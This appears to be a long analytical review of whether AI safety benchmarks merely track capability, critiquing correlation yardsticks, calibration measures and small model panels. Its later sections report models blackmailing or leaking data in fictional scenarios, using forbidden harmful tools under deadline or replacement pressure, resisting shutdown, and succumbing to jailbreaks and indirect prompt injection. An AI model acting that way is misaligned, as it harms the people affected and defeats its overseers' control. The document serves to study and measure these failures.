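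Instruction tuning strengthened the link with capability on some tests. CybersecEval2, a set of cybersecurity tests, includes one on refusing to help with attacks, and its correlation with capability went from −19.6% in base models to +40.4% in chat models. Another test measures how often a model suggests safe code when asked to write a program. Its correlation went from −48.9% to −85.8%, so the more capable chat models tended to write insecure code more often.

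Tests of rule-following correlate less with capability as the conditions become more hostile. IFEval, which uses checkable instructions, correlates with capability at 57.8% among chat models. RuLES tests whether a model keeps to the rules of a simple scenario. Its basic cases correlate at 41.6%, and the cases in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules correlate at 16.1%.

#### Hazardous knowledge

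WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out a cyberattack. A model earns a higher safety score by getting more of them wrong. This score's correlations with general capabilities are −81% to −88%, as one would expect from an ordinary test of biology, chemistry or computing scored in reverse. When the conference version replaces the general capabilities score with one for knowledge alone, the correlations strengthen to between −93% and −96%.

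Researchers use WMDP mainly to test unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while leaving its other knowledge intact. Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it by default. They also take this as evidence that raising capability does not lower overall risk, even if it makes models more truthful.

### Calibration and the Brier score

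A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration and found that one mostly measures accuracy.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. A lower score is better. In the simplest version, only the confidence in the chosen answer counts. Let c be that confidence and a the share of answers at that level of confidence that are right. A right answer contributes (1 − c)² and a wrong one contributes c², so the average is

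a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right, (c − a)², is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second, a(1 − a), is the refinement term, which depends only on accuracy. It is largest when the model is right half the time and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. For a model that uses many levels of confidence, both terms are averages over those levels. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first term.

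Two invented models illustrate the difference. Each of them always gives the same confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Y | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Model X is perfectly calibrated and model Y is overconfident by nine points, but Y has a much better Brier score because it is right more often.

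On MMLU questions, the chat models' Brier scores, reversed so that higher is better, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation for RMS calibration error was 20.1%. The results for image classifiers were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. Unlike the other results, these are correlations with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score. Using accuracy on the same questions makes a high correlation more likely for the Brier score.

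Temperature tuning further tests the explanation. It rescales a model's confidence to fit its accuracy better without changing its answers, which shrinks the calibration term and leaves mostly refinement. The Brier score should then follow accuracy even more closely. With tuning, the correlation rose from 95.5% to 99.9% on MMLU and from 83.4% to 96.7% on the medical questions of MedQA.

RMS error is more closely related to accuracy than the MMLU figure alone suggests. Without tuning, its correlation with accuracy was 38.6% on MedQA and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The conference version also differs from the preprint on the Brier score. It reports only a slight relationship with the capabilities score and interprets this as a sign that calibration worsens as capability rises. The decomposition of the Brier score makes the preprint's account more convincing, because a large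 fall in the refinement term should improve the score unless overconfidence cancels out the gain.

The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model. If the model's answers stay the same, so does its accuracy, and a better score must come from better confidence estimates. Between different models, a better score may instead come from higher accuracy.

### "Around half", and whether intuition could have predicted it

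Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability, and their tables are consistent with this. The tables cover 20 tests, counting WMDP once and including the two calibration measures. Ten of these have correlations with capability above 40%, and Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below that level. Four more have correlations below −40%, so scores on 14 of the 20 tests are at least moderately related to capability, either positively or negatively.

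The fraction depends on which tests the researchers chose. Three of the ten are tests of altered or adversarial text, two are question sets for oversight experiments, and one is the Brier score. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as hidden backdoors in models. "Around half" therefore describes a selection of tests popular in 2024, not safety benchmarks in general.

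The preprint makes the stronger claim that intuition predicts these correlations badly. For most safety areas, it lists plausible arguments both for and against a correlation with capability. For robustness, one argument is that it is separate from intelligence, just as tolerating poison well does not make a person cleverer. Another is that a truly intelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. The results support each argument on some tests, since AdvGLUE scores rise with capability but jailbreak resistance does not.

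This shows that a general argument about robustness cannot predict the result for every benchmark with that label. It does not show how well people predict individual results, because Ren and colleagues never asked anyone to guess the correlations in advance. Some were easy to guess. Ren and colleagues skip the arguments about WMDP because they consider its correlation obviously negative, and few people would be surprised that a graduate science test tracks capability. The strongest evidence against relying on intuition comes from similar-sounding tests that diverge, such as the two versions of BBQ or the two measures of calibration. The comparison gives much less support to the preprint's further conclusion that alignment theory, which reasons from large-scale risks down to research problems, is counterproductive as a guide to research.

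### The recommendations

The preprint recommends that researchers report the capabilities correlation of any new safety benchmark and design benchmarks around safety properties that do not improve with capability. It also recommends that developers claim better safety only if safety has improved by more than capability would explain, and they should not support the claim with benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities.

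A simpler remedy would be to keep the existing benchmarks and agree on how to use them, for instance by comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early research on how well image classifiers classify blurred or noisy pictures used scores that corrected for general accuracy, but later work went back to uncorrected scores. Ren and colleagues prefer measures with the correction built in, such as RMS calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term.

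The conference version makes two recommendations, which apply at different stages. It advises researchers to work on safety benchmarks with low capabilities correlations, and also to develop methods that raise those correlations. The second recommendation seems to contradict the preprint, and the conference version calls a high correlation "a good outcome" for a meaningful safety measure. A low correlation marks a problem that bigger models will not solve by themselves. If a new training method makes the safety score rise with capability, later models should become safer on that measure without further work, and researchers can move on to other problems. The correlation for refusals to help with cyberattacks shifted in this way from base to chat models.

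A benchmark's correlation can therefore change as training methods do, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring it again for new kinds of model. adamk, who co-wrote their summary, agrees in its discussion that the correlations depend on the chosen models and capability benchmarks and may not hold for more capable models. adamk and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, whose scores seemed less closely tied to scale among earlier, weaker models. They thought it reasonable to predict that sycophancy scores would also become more closely tied to scale.

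## What a high, low or negative correlation proves

A benchmark's capabilities correlation is not enough on its own to establish any of the three conclusions that Ren and colleagues draw from it. They take a high correlation to indicate that the benchmark probably measures capability rather than a separate safety attribute, a low one to indicate that it measures something distinct, and a negative one to indicate that models get less safe as they get more capable.

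### The yardsticks

To judge whether a correlation is high, Ren and colleagues compare it with the 81.5% correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics and the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks. They treat anything below 40% as low, but don't explain why they chose that cut-off.

The SAT and the ACT are two tests of one subject, while the 67.5% figure comes from tests as different as medical questions and word problems, so they set different standards for a high correlation. A safety benchmark that only matches the 67.5% figure may be as distinct from the other benchmarks as they are from one another.

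Both yardsticks also describe pairs of single tests, whereas the capabilities score is a composite of twelve, which raises its correlations with outside tests. Suppose that b standardised benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and that an outside benchmark correlates with each of them at r too. The sum of the b benchmarks has a variance of b + b(b − 1)r, and its covariance with the outside benchmark is br. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation:

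r√b / √(1 + (b − 1)r)

With r = 0.675 and b = 12, this is 2.34 / 2.90, or about 0.81. Ren and colleagues do not make this correction, although it needs only their figures. The formula weights all benchmarks equally, unlike their score, but adamk expected a plain average to give very similar results, in the forum discussion of the work.

QuALITY, ETHICS, ANLI, the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and the dialogue part of HaluEval (89.2%) all reach at least 81%. MT-Bench (78.7%) and GPQA (77.7%) are well above the uncorrected yardstick of 67.5% but slightly below the corrected one.

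The formula can also convert a benchmark's correlation with the composite into the average correlation it would have with single capability benchmarks. That average is the figure to compare with 67.5%.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the composite (%) | Equivalent average with single benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 88.8 | 74 |
| ETHICS | 82.2 | 69 |
| MT-Bench | 78.7 | 66 |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1 | 52 |
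| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8 | 38 |
| The cut-off for "low" | 40.0 | 34 |

A benchmark can correlate below 81% with the capability score and still measure capability, because capability benchmarks differ among themselves. If each of the twelve were correlated with a score based on the other eleven, MATH would be at about 57% and the rest at roughly 76% to 87%. Chatbot Arena and AdvGLUE (65.5%) are both above MATH. If MATH counts as a capability benchmark, a correlation in the sixties cannot show that a safety benchmark measures something other than capability.

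The SAT and ACT figure needs a similar correction. If measurement error were the only reason the two sections disagree, each would correlate with an error-free measure of mathematical ability at √0.815, or about 90%. A safety benchmark that was redundant with capability in this strict sense should therefore have a correlation with capability close to 90%. Of the safety benchmarks that reach 81%, only QuALITY and the HaluEval dialogues come that close.

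### Low correlations in a small panel

A panel of 26 models is too small to measure a correlation near the cut-off precisely. For a measured correlation of 0.40, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.68. The benchmark's true correlation with capability could therefore be almost zero, or as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Narrowing the interval to about 0.10 on either side would take roughly 270 independent models.

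With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 to differ from zero at the usual 5% significance level. A "low" correlation in this panel, meaning one below 0.40, therefore shows little more than that the correlation is not clearly different from zero. If a benchmark's true correlation were 0.55, the measured correlation would still fall below 0.40 about one time in six.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports two correlations that weakened sharply as more models were tested. Both involve R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and judges whether they were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. At first, this score also seemed to trade off against safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. That correlation was −0.64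 with seven models and +0.02 with 18.

When seven of the 18 models were picked at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 a quarter of the time. Two unrelated tests would produce correlations this strong about as often. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range that includes the later correlation in only one of these cases. For −0.64 with seven models, the interval is about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes the later value. For 0.85 with nine models, it is about 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later value of 0.16. The formula assumes a random sample of models, which researchers rarely have.

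A null result can be just as uninformative. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, the same study found no significant association between any of three safety tests and success at retail tasks. But with 19 models, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the researchers say the result does not establish discriminant validity.

### How noise makes a test look distinct

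Random error in a benchmark pulls its correlations towards zero, an effect called attenuation. For Pearson correlations the formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from error. Researchers can estimate it by splitting a test in two and checking how strongly models' scores on the two halves correlate.

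Suppose a hypothetical safety test has 100 questions and a hypothetical capability test has 1,900. On both, the models' true scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Random selection of questions adds an error of about 5 points on the short test and 1.1 points on the long one, so the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.95. If the true correlation between safety and capability is 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.95), or 0.55. The safety test looks fairly distinct only because half of the variance in its scores is noise. Even if it measured nothing but capability, its expected correlation with the longer test would be no higher than 0.69.

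Reliability also falls when models' scores barely differ, as on MACHIAVELLI and on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs on which most models scored around 100%. Error probably makes up a larger share of the variance in these scores, which would weaken the tests' correlations with other benchmarks regardless of what they measure. Ren and colleagues do not report reliabilities for the safety benchmarks, so readers cannot use the published figures to correct the correlations for this error.

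### Strong negative correlations

WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, has an overall correlation of −88.6% with the capabilities score, and ETHICS has one of +82.2%. Squaring these correlations shows that WMDP shares 78% of its variance in ranks with capability and ETHICS shares 68%, so WMDP is at least as closely related to capability as ETHICS is.

The correlation is negative only because Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers. If they had counted right answers, it would have been +88.6%, higher than for nine of the twelve benchmarks that make up the capabilities score.

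*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ignores the sign of a correlation when it tests whether a benchmark belongs with one concept or another, because it follows a definition of discriminant validity by the methodologists Rönkkö and Cho in which only the size matters. Ren and colleagues instead ask whether a developer could pass off a capability gain as a safety gain, and the answer to that depends on the sign.

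| Benchmark | Correlation (%) | Can a capability gain pass as a safety gain? | Is the score statistically distinct from capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | +82.2 | Yes | No |
| WMDP | −88.6 | No, the score falls | No |
| Sycophancy | −66.8 | No, the score falls | Only partly |
| CrowS-Pairs | +28.5 | Not reliably | Possibly, but noise could explain it |

A strong negative correlation also allows the reverse misrepresentation, in which a developer presents a weak model as a safe one. For example, anything that makes a model worse at biology or computing will tend to improve its WMDP score.

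The sign of a correlation could also change while a benchmark's questions stay the same. A forum commenter called shash42 pointed out that if developers start to remove hazardous knowledge from new models, benchmarks that test for it will begin to correlate positively with capability. A developer could then use a general improvement in its models to suggest progress on weapons risk.

### Slope and the need for equal intervals

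Correlation measures how consistently a safety score rises with capability, but not how far it rises. In a diagram of their method, Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as usable for safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high slope. The slope is the average change in the safety score for each unit of capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the methods section never mentions slope and that it adds little to the correlation. For a straight line fitted to the scores, the relationship is:

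slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capabilities scores)

Once the correlation is known, the only new information about the safety benchmark is how widely its scores vary, but that still matters in practice. Suppose two safety tests both correlate with capability at 0.8, but scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 1 point on the other. A one-standard-deviation increase in capability goes with a rise of 12 points on the first test and 0.8 points on the second. If a new safety method adds 5 points to both scores, an ordinary capability gain could easily account for the result on the first test, but it would take a gain of more than six standard deviations to account for it on the second.

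adamk made much the same argument in reply. When scores vary little between models, a targeted safety method will usually have a disproportionately large effect, so capability gains are less likely to hide it. adamk added that this is not always true, and that low variation may have nothing to do with a benchmark's quality. Scores near 100% also vary little, for example, and leave a safety method almost no room to improve them.

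The slopes that Ren and colleagues published are hard to use because they have no units. For TruthfulQA, the slope is 30.8 among base models and 38.2 among chat models. The chat models' capabilities scores span 12.4 units, so a slope of 38.2 percentage points per unit would mean a rise of more than 400 points on a test scored out of 100. The researchers must have rescaled one of the variables.

Slope also requires a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Benchmark scores can rank models roughly correctly but cannot measure the size of the capability gaps between them.

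More elaborate indices have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an assumed S-shaped curve to convert scores into capability. On that curve, a model that scores 88% on a typical benchmark is three units above one that scores 27%. A different curve could halve or double that gap, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well.

Lewis writes about claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, but the argument applies equally to safety scores. Suppose a safety score rises from 60% to 80% and then to 95% over two equal steps in capability. The slope falls in percentage points, where the gains are 20 and 15, but rises in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), where the gains are 0.98 and 1.56. The Spearman correlation is the same on both scales, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

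If a safety method raises a small model's score on a test above that of a much larger model without the method, then the method improved the score more than the extra size did. This conclusion depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds on any scale that preserves that order.

### Shared causes and the choice of models

Two different properties can correlate because both depend on a third. Among children of different ages, for example, height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. If training compute correlated at 0.9 with both capability and a safety score, and nothing else connected them, capability and the safety score would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is as high as the corrected yardstick.

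Ren and colleagues go further, calling GPQA and QuALITY redundant with capability and warning of the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two measures differ because their names do. Their claim is easy to accept for those two benchmarks, because both consist of difficult questions with right answers. For other benchmarks, a shared cause is a serious alternative explanation. In the forum discussion, shash42 suggested that more capable models tend to be newer, and that their developers may also have applied more safety research to them. The correlation would then reflect how AI has developed rather than what the benchmark measures.

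adamk agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, and defended them as a practical starting point for finding the safety problems that will persist with scale. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's methods section. It is also easier to defend, since a forecast can be useful without a known cause, provided that developers go on training models in much the same way.

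shash42 also warned that researchers could lower a correlation artificially by choosing more models with safety training. They could do it by narrowing the range of capability too. If a panel had half the spread in capability and the same scatter around the line, a correlation of 0.81 would fall to about 0.57. No fixed percentage can therefore serve as a yardstick for every panel, and figures for students are a rough guide at best.

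adamk's preferred answer was to compare only models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from one family. An earlier draft of the paper gave more weight to this idea. The drawback is the loss of precision. The largest family among the chat models has eight members, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 across eight models runs from about 0.22 to 0.96.

Two benchmarks may also correlate because they share a format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple choice marked by exact match, sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Most of the twelve capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so a multiple-choice safety benchmark may correlate with them partly because of its format.

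### Safety properties that improve with scale

A model that gives fewer false answers is safer in that respect, whether the improvement comes from a special training method or from a larger network. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and their advice to leave such properties to the builders of bigger models depends on it. adamk and colleagues add that if AI systems automate AI research, safety work may get only a small share of the computing power, which should not be used for goals that amount to raising intelligence.

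The paper's abstract goes further and defines AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Under this definition, work on truthfulness could stop being safety research because the panel of models changed. The definition may suit a funder choosing between projects, but it is a poor account of what makes a system safe.

A correlation alone isn't enough to support the argument, even as advice on priorities. Ranks show which model is best, but not whether it is good enough. A correlation of 81% is possible whether the top model answers 60% or 99% of the questions truthfully.

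The correlation also depends on how models behave on the test. Ren and colleagues list as dubious the argument that a model's abilities might carry over to unfamiliar situations while its intended goals do not. Their data cannot refute this argument, because people who accept it and people who reject it would both expect a high correlation on familiar questions. adamk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture how a safety property could diverge from capability.

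*The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum post, starts from the same observation about growing computing power and concludes that solutions to AI safety should improve with compute. One of its examples is debate, in which two AI assistants argue a question. A longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that the method encourages honesty. Another example is control exercises, in which one team plays a scheming model and another tries to stop it. Longer exercises should give more reliable estimates of how often scheming would succeed.

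The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest, because adamk and colleagues also want training methods that tie safety to capability. If such a method worked and every developer adopted it, real safety research would make safety benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities. A high correlation is a warning about how developers might use a score, but it cannot show whether safety work improved that score.

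### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues' statement that a low correlation with capability indicates a distinct attribute is too strong. A list of models in alphabetical order would probably have a low correlation too, and it would measure nothing about safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality, and they repeat the caution for the bias tests.

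Agreement with other tests of the same property would be better evidence, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* explains why this comparison is hard to apply to AI. Few if any benchmarks have passed a thorough validity check, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be faulty. Developers also describe only loosely what their benchmarks measure, so if two bias benchmarks disagree, one may be invalid, or they may measure different kinds of bias equally well.

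The study tests a suspect benchmark by comparing its correlations with two groups of benchmarks, rather than by applying a fixed cut-off. It averages the size of the correlations with benchmarks of the same concept, then subtracts this from the equivalent average for benchmarks of a rival concept. A positive result means the suspect benchmark is more closely related to the rival concept. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeat the calculation 5,000 times with resampled model families, which accounts for the similarity of related models. The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

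## Later panels: agent safety, harmful propensity and refusal

Ren and colleagues' panels end in mid-2024, and most of their safety tests ask a model one question at a time. Later studies use newer models and often test them as agents, which can use tools such as email or a database to complete a task. A developer can filter harmful text before anyone reads it, but an agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone can stop it.

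### Blackmail and jailbreaks against one capability score

*Safety, or Just Capability?* uses its own capability tests instead of relying on scores that developers publish. Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and its capability score is the average of the two standardised results. This score reflects knowledge and reasoning on written questions, not skill with tools. The original panel has 21 models with this score, released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025.

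The researchers compared this capability score with scores on two safety tests. The misalignment test uses fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. Each model makes 100 decisions, and its score is the share in which it does neither. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The jailbreak test uses 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection, each inserted into three published jailbreak templates. On both tests a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation with capability means more capable models behave worse.

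Among the 21 models, capability had a Spearman correlation of +0.60 with success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks, −0.45 with the misalignment score and +0.08 with the jailbreak score. More capable models therefore tended to complete more of the tasks, but also to blackmail or leak more often, which lowers the misalignment score.

The jailbreak test originally used only one role-play template, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Half the panel therefore tied for the top score, which tends to weaken the test's correlation with capability. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score.

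### A negative correlation that new models did not repeat

In July 2026, the researchers added 19 models in two stages. They chose the second group after seeing the results for the first.

| Models | Number | Capability and misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First group added | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second group added | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Old and new together | 40 | −0.16 |

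Before testing the second group, the researchers predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44, the original figure before a small rescaling. The estimate of −0.16 fell within the predicted range, but its 95% interval (−0.54 to +0.22) includes −0.44. The pooled figure is also not an independent test, because it includes the 21 models that prompted the follow-up.

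The new models don't show that the original correlation was wrong. By the usual formula, the gap between −0.45 and +0.07 is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. The original interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09, so the first panel was also compatible with no relationship. To check whether a different mix of developers could explain the change, the researchers drew sets of 21 models from the larger pool, with the same number from each developer as in the original panel. The median correlation was −0.17, so the mix of developers alone doesn't explain the weaker result. A real difference between model generations is possible, but there is too little data to establish one.

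Small panels give imprecise correlations, as the intervals for the 2024 panel showed, and this follow-up shows that checks within a panel can give false reassurance. Capability's correlation with misalignment safety had been 1.00 lower than its correlation with task success. This gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever single model or developer the researchers left out, and it was at least 0.5 in 97% of random subsets of ten models. Yet one of the two correlations became much weaker when the researchers added new models. Leaving out models one at a time can reveal whether a single model produces a result, but every subset still comes from the same 21 models and shares whatever is unusual about them. The researchers did not run the new models on the customer-service tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have shrunk.

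The first six new models had a correlation of +0.54, but a sample that small can mislead about whether newer models have reversed the trend. With six models, two unrelated measures produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 30% of the time.

Selection probably contributed to the shrinkage too, because researchers are more likely to pursue striking correlations, and striking estimates from small samples tend to be too large. But the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 among 21 models to +0.34 among 41, with an interval of +0.03 to +0.60. That change could also be due to chance.

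Random error in the misalignment test only partly explains why the pooled correlation is weak. Models' scores on the blackmail and leaking scenarios correlated at 0.54, which implies a reliability of about 0.70 for the two combined. By the attenuation formula, this much error would reduce a true correlation of −0.55 to roughly −0.45, but it wouldn't reduce a strong correlation to −0.16.

### Differences between developers

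The larger panel has enough models from each of six developers to calculate a separate correlation for each developer. Differences between developers, such as how much effort each puts into safety training, do not affect these correlations.

| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
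| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |

The averages are near zero, but few of the individual developers' figures are. At OpenAI and Anthropic, more capable models were safer on both tests. At Mistral, the four models' capability ranking was the exact reverse of their misalignment safety ranking. These figures are all imprecise. For example, four models would be ranked in exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24. The figures still give reason to doubt that capability affects safety in the same direction at every developer.

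Differences between developers were larger and clearer. To measure them, the researchers converted safety and capability to ranks and subtracted the part of each model's safety rank that its capability rank predicted. Across seven developers with at least three models each, differences between developers accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in misalignment and 67% in jailbreaks. Assigning the 33 models to developers at random would give an expected share of about 19%, so the researchers also report effect sizes corrected for the number of groups, which are 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks.

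o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly equal capability scores, but on the misalignment test, where 1 is a perfect score, they scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 respectively. The overall result doesn't depend on any one developer, since leaving out each developer's models in turn gave effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

These figures make any correlation across a panel of models from different developers harder to interpret, because its sign can depend on whether the most capable models happen to come from the developers whose models are safer. The figures do not prove that developers' safety training caused the differences, since the models may also differ in abilities that matter to an agent but that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

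### Harmful tools under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what an agent would do separately from what it can do. They gave each agent a task and two simulated tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool represents a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). The instructions name the harmful tool, describe its consequences and warn the agent not to use it.

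Each test runs as follows:

1. The agent gathers the information it needs and calls the safe tool.
2. The safe tool always returns an error. The message explains that the fault lies in the underlying system and not in the agent's request.
3. The agent has up to 12 turns to try again, write messages or give up.
4. A message then raises the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace the agent. There are 12 such messages, each more severe than the last and often from someone more senior.
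5. The test ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or when the messages run out.

The propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four areas. A higher score means a less safe model. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, and Sehwag and colleagues ran each with six kinds of pressure. In another version, they gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name but kept the warning.

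| Model | No pressure (%) | Full pressure (%) | Full pressure, innocent name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
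| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the answer was no in more than 99% of scenarios. The models' failures under pressure therefore reflect a tendency to use the tool rather than a lack of knowledge about the rule.

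Test conditions affect the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash was third safest without pressure and second least safe with it. Across the 12 models, the Spearman correlation between scores with and without pressure is 0.64. Renaming the tool raised nearly every score but changed the order much less, with a correlation of 0.93 between the last two columns.

Sehwag and colleagues compared propensity with capability, which they measured using ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They report a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that capability is largely decoupled from safety. In the text, they call this a correlation with safety, defined as 100 minus the propensity score, but in the plot's caption they call it a correlation with propensity. It is therefore unclear whether the higher-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe.

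The correlation of +0.10 is too weak for its sign to matter much, and it is imprecise because the panel has only 12 models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. This rules out a correlation as strong as those between capability and the 2024 question sets on ethics or truthfulness, but not a moderate one in either direction. LMArena ratings are also an indirect measure of capability, since they record which answers users prefer.

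Scores under pressure differed by developer here too, with the three Gemini models at 68% to 79% and the four OpenAI models at 10.5% to 46%. Within a developer's lineup, the larger or more expensive model was again not always safer. Llama 3.1 70B was safer than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly less safe than the two cheaper Gemini models.

Sehwag and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3 and o3-mini to write and check the scenarios, which people then reviewed. This is a weakness because all four models are also in the panel, and a model might respond differently to scenarios that resemble its own writing. The safe tool never works, so the scores cover only situations in which an agent cannot finish the job honestly, and an agent that gives up counts as safe.

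### Attack competitions and other agent tests

Researchers compared capability with resistance to attack in two public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a negative correlation between capability and vulnerability, which would mean that more capable models are harder to attack. The paper calls the correlation non-negligible but finds little or no consistent pattern across individual models. For instance, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

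*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. The researchers concluded that model family and training methods mattered more than capability, much as in the misalignment and jailbreak panel.

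The researchers also tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Models therefore seem to rank in a fairly stable order of robustness to injection, even though capability explains that order poorly.

The AgentMisalignment benchmark (2025) consists of nine tests of behaviour such as avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown and seeking power. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, more capable agents were more misaligned on average. That matches the result for the original 21 models in the blackmail and leaking test, but not the result for the 19 added later.

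### Agreement among agent-safety tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* found little agreement between InjecAgent and two other agent-safety benchmarks, though tests of a single property should rank models in much the same order. Resistance to injection on InjecAgent correlated at +0.30 with recognising harmless records on R-Judge, and at −0.33 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Noise from the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these results, because all three scores had a reliability of at least 0.96. The researchers did not expect close agreement, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours.

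The researchers did expect AgentHarm and the jailbreak test to correlate, because both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. With capability held fixed, the correlation was +0.72 among 19 models. It had been +0.50 when the jailbreak test used a single template, which half of the models resisted completely. This is the kind of convergent validity that was missing from the 2024 comparison. The 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and the result covers only models that could complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. In the same analysis, AgentHarm correlated at only +0.13 with the misalignment score.

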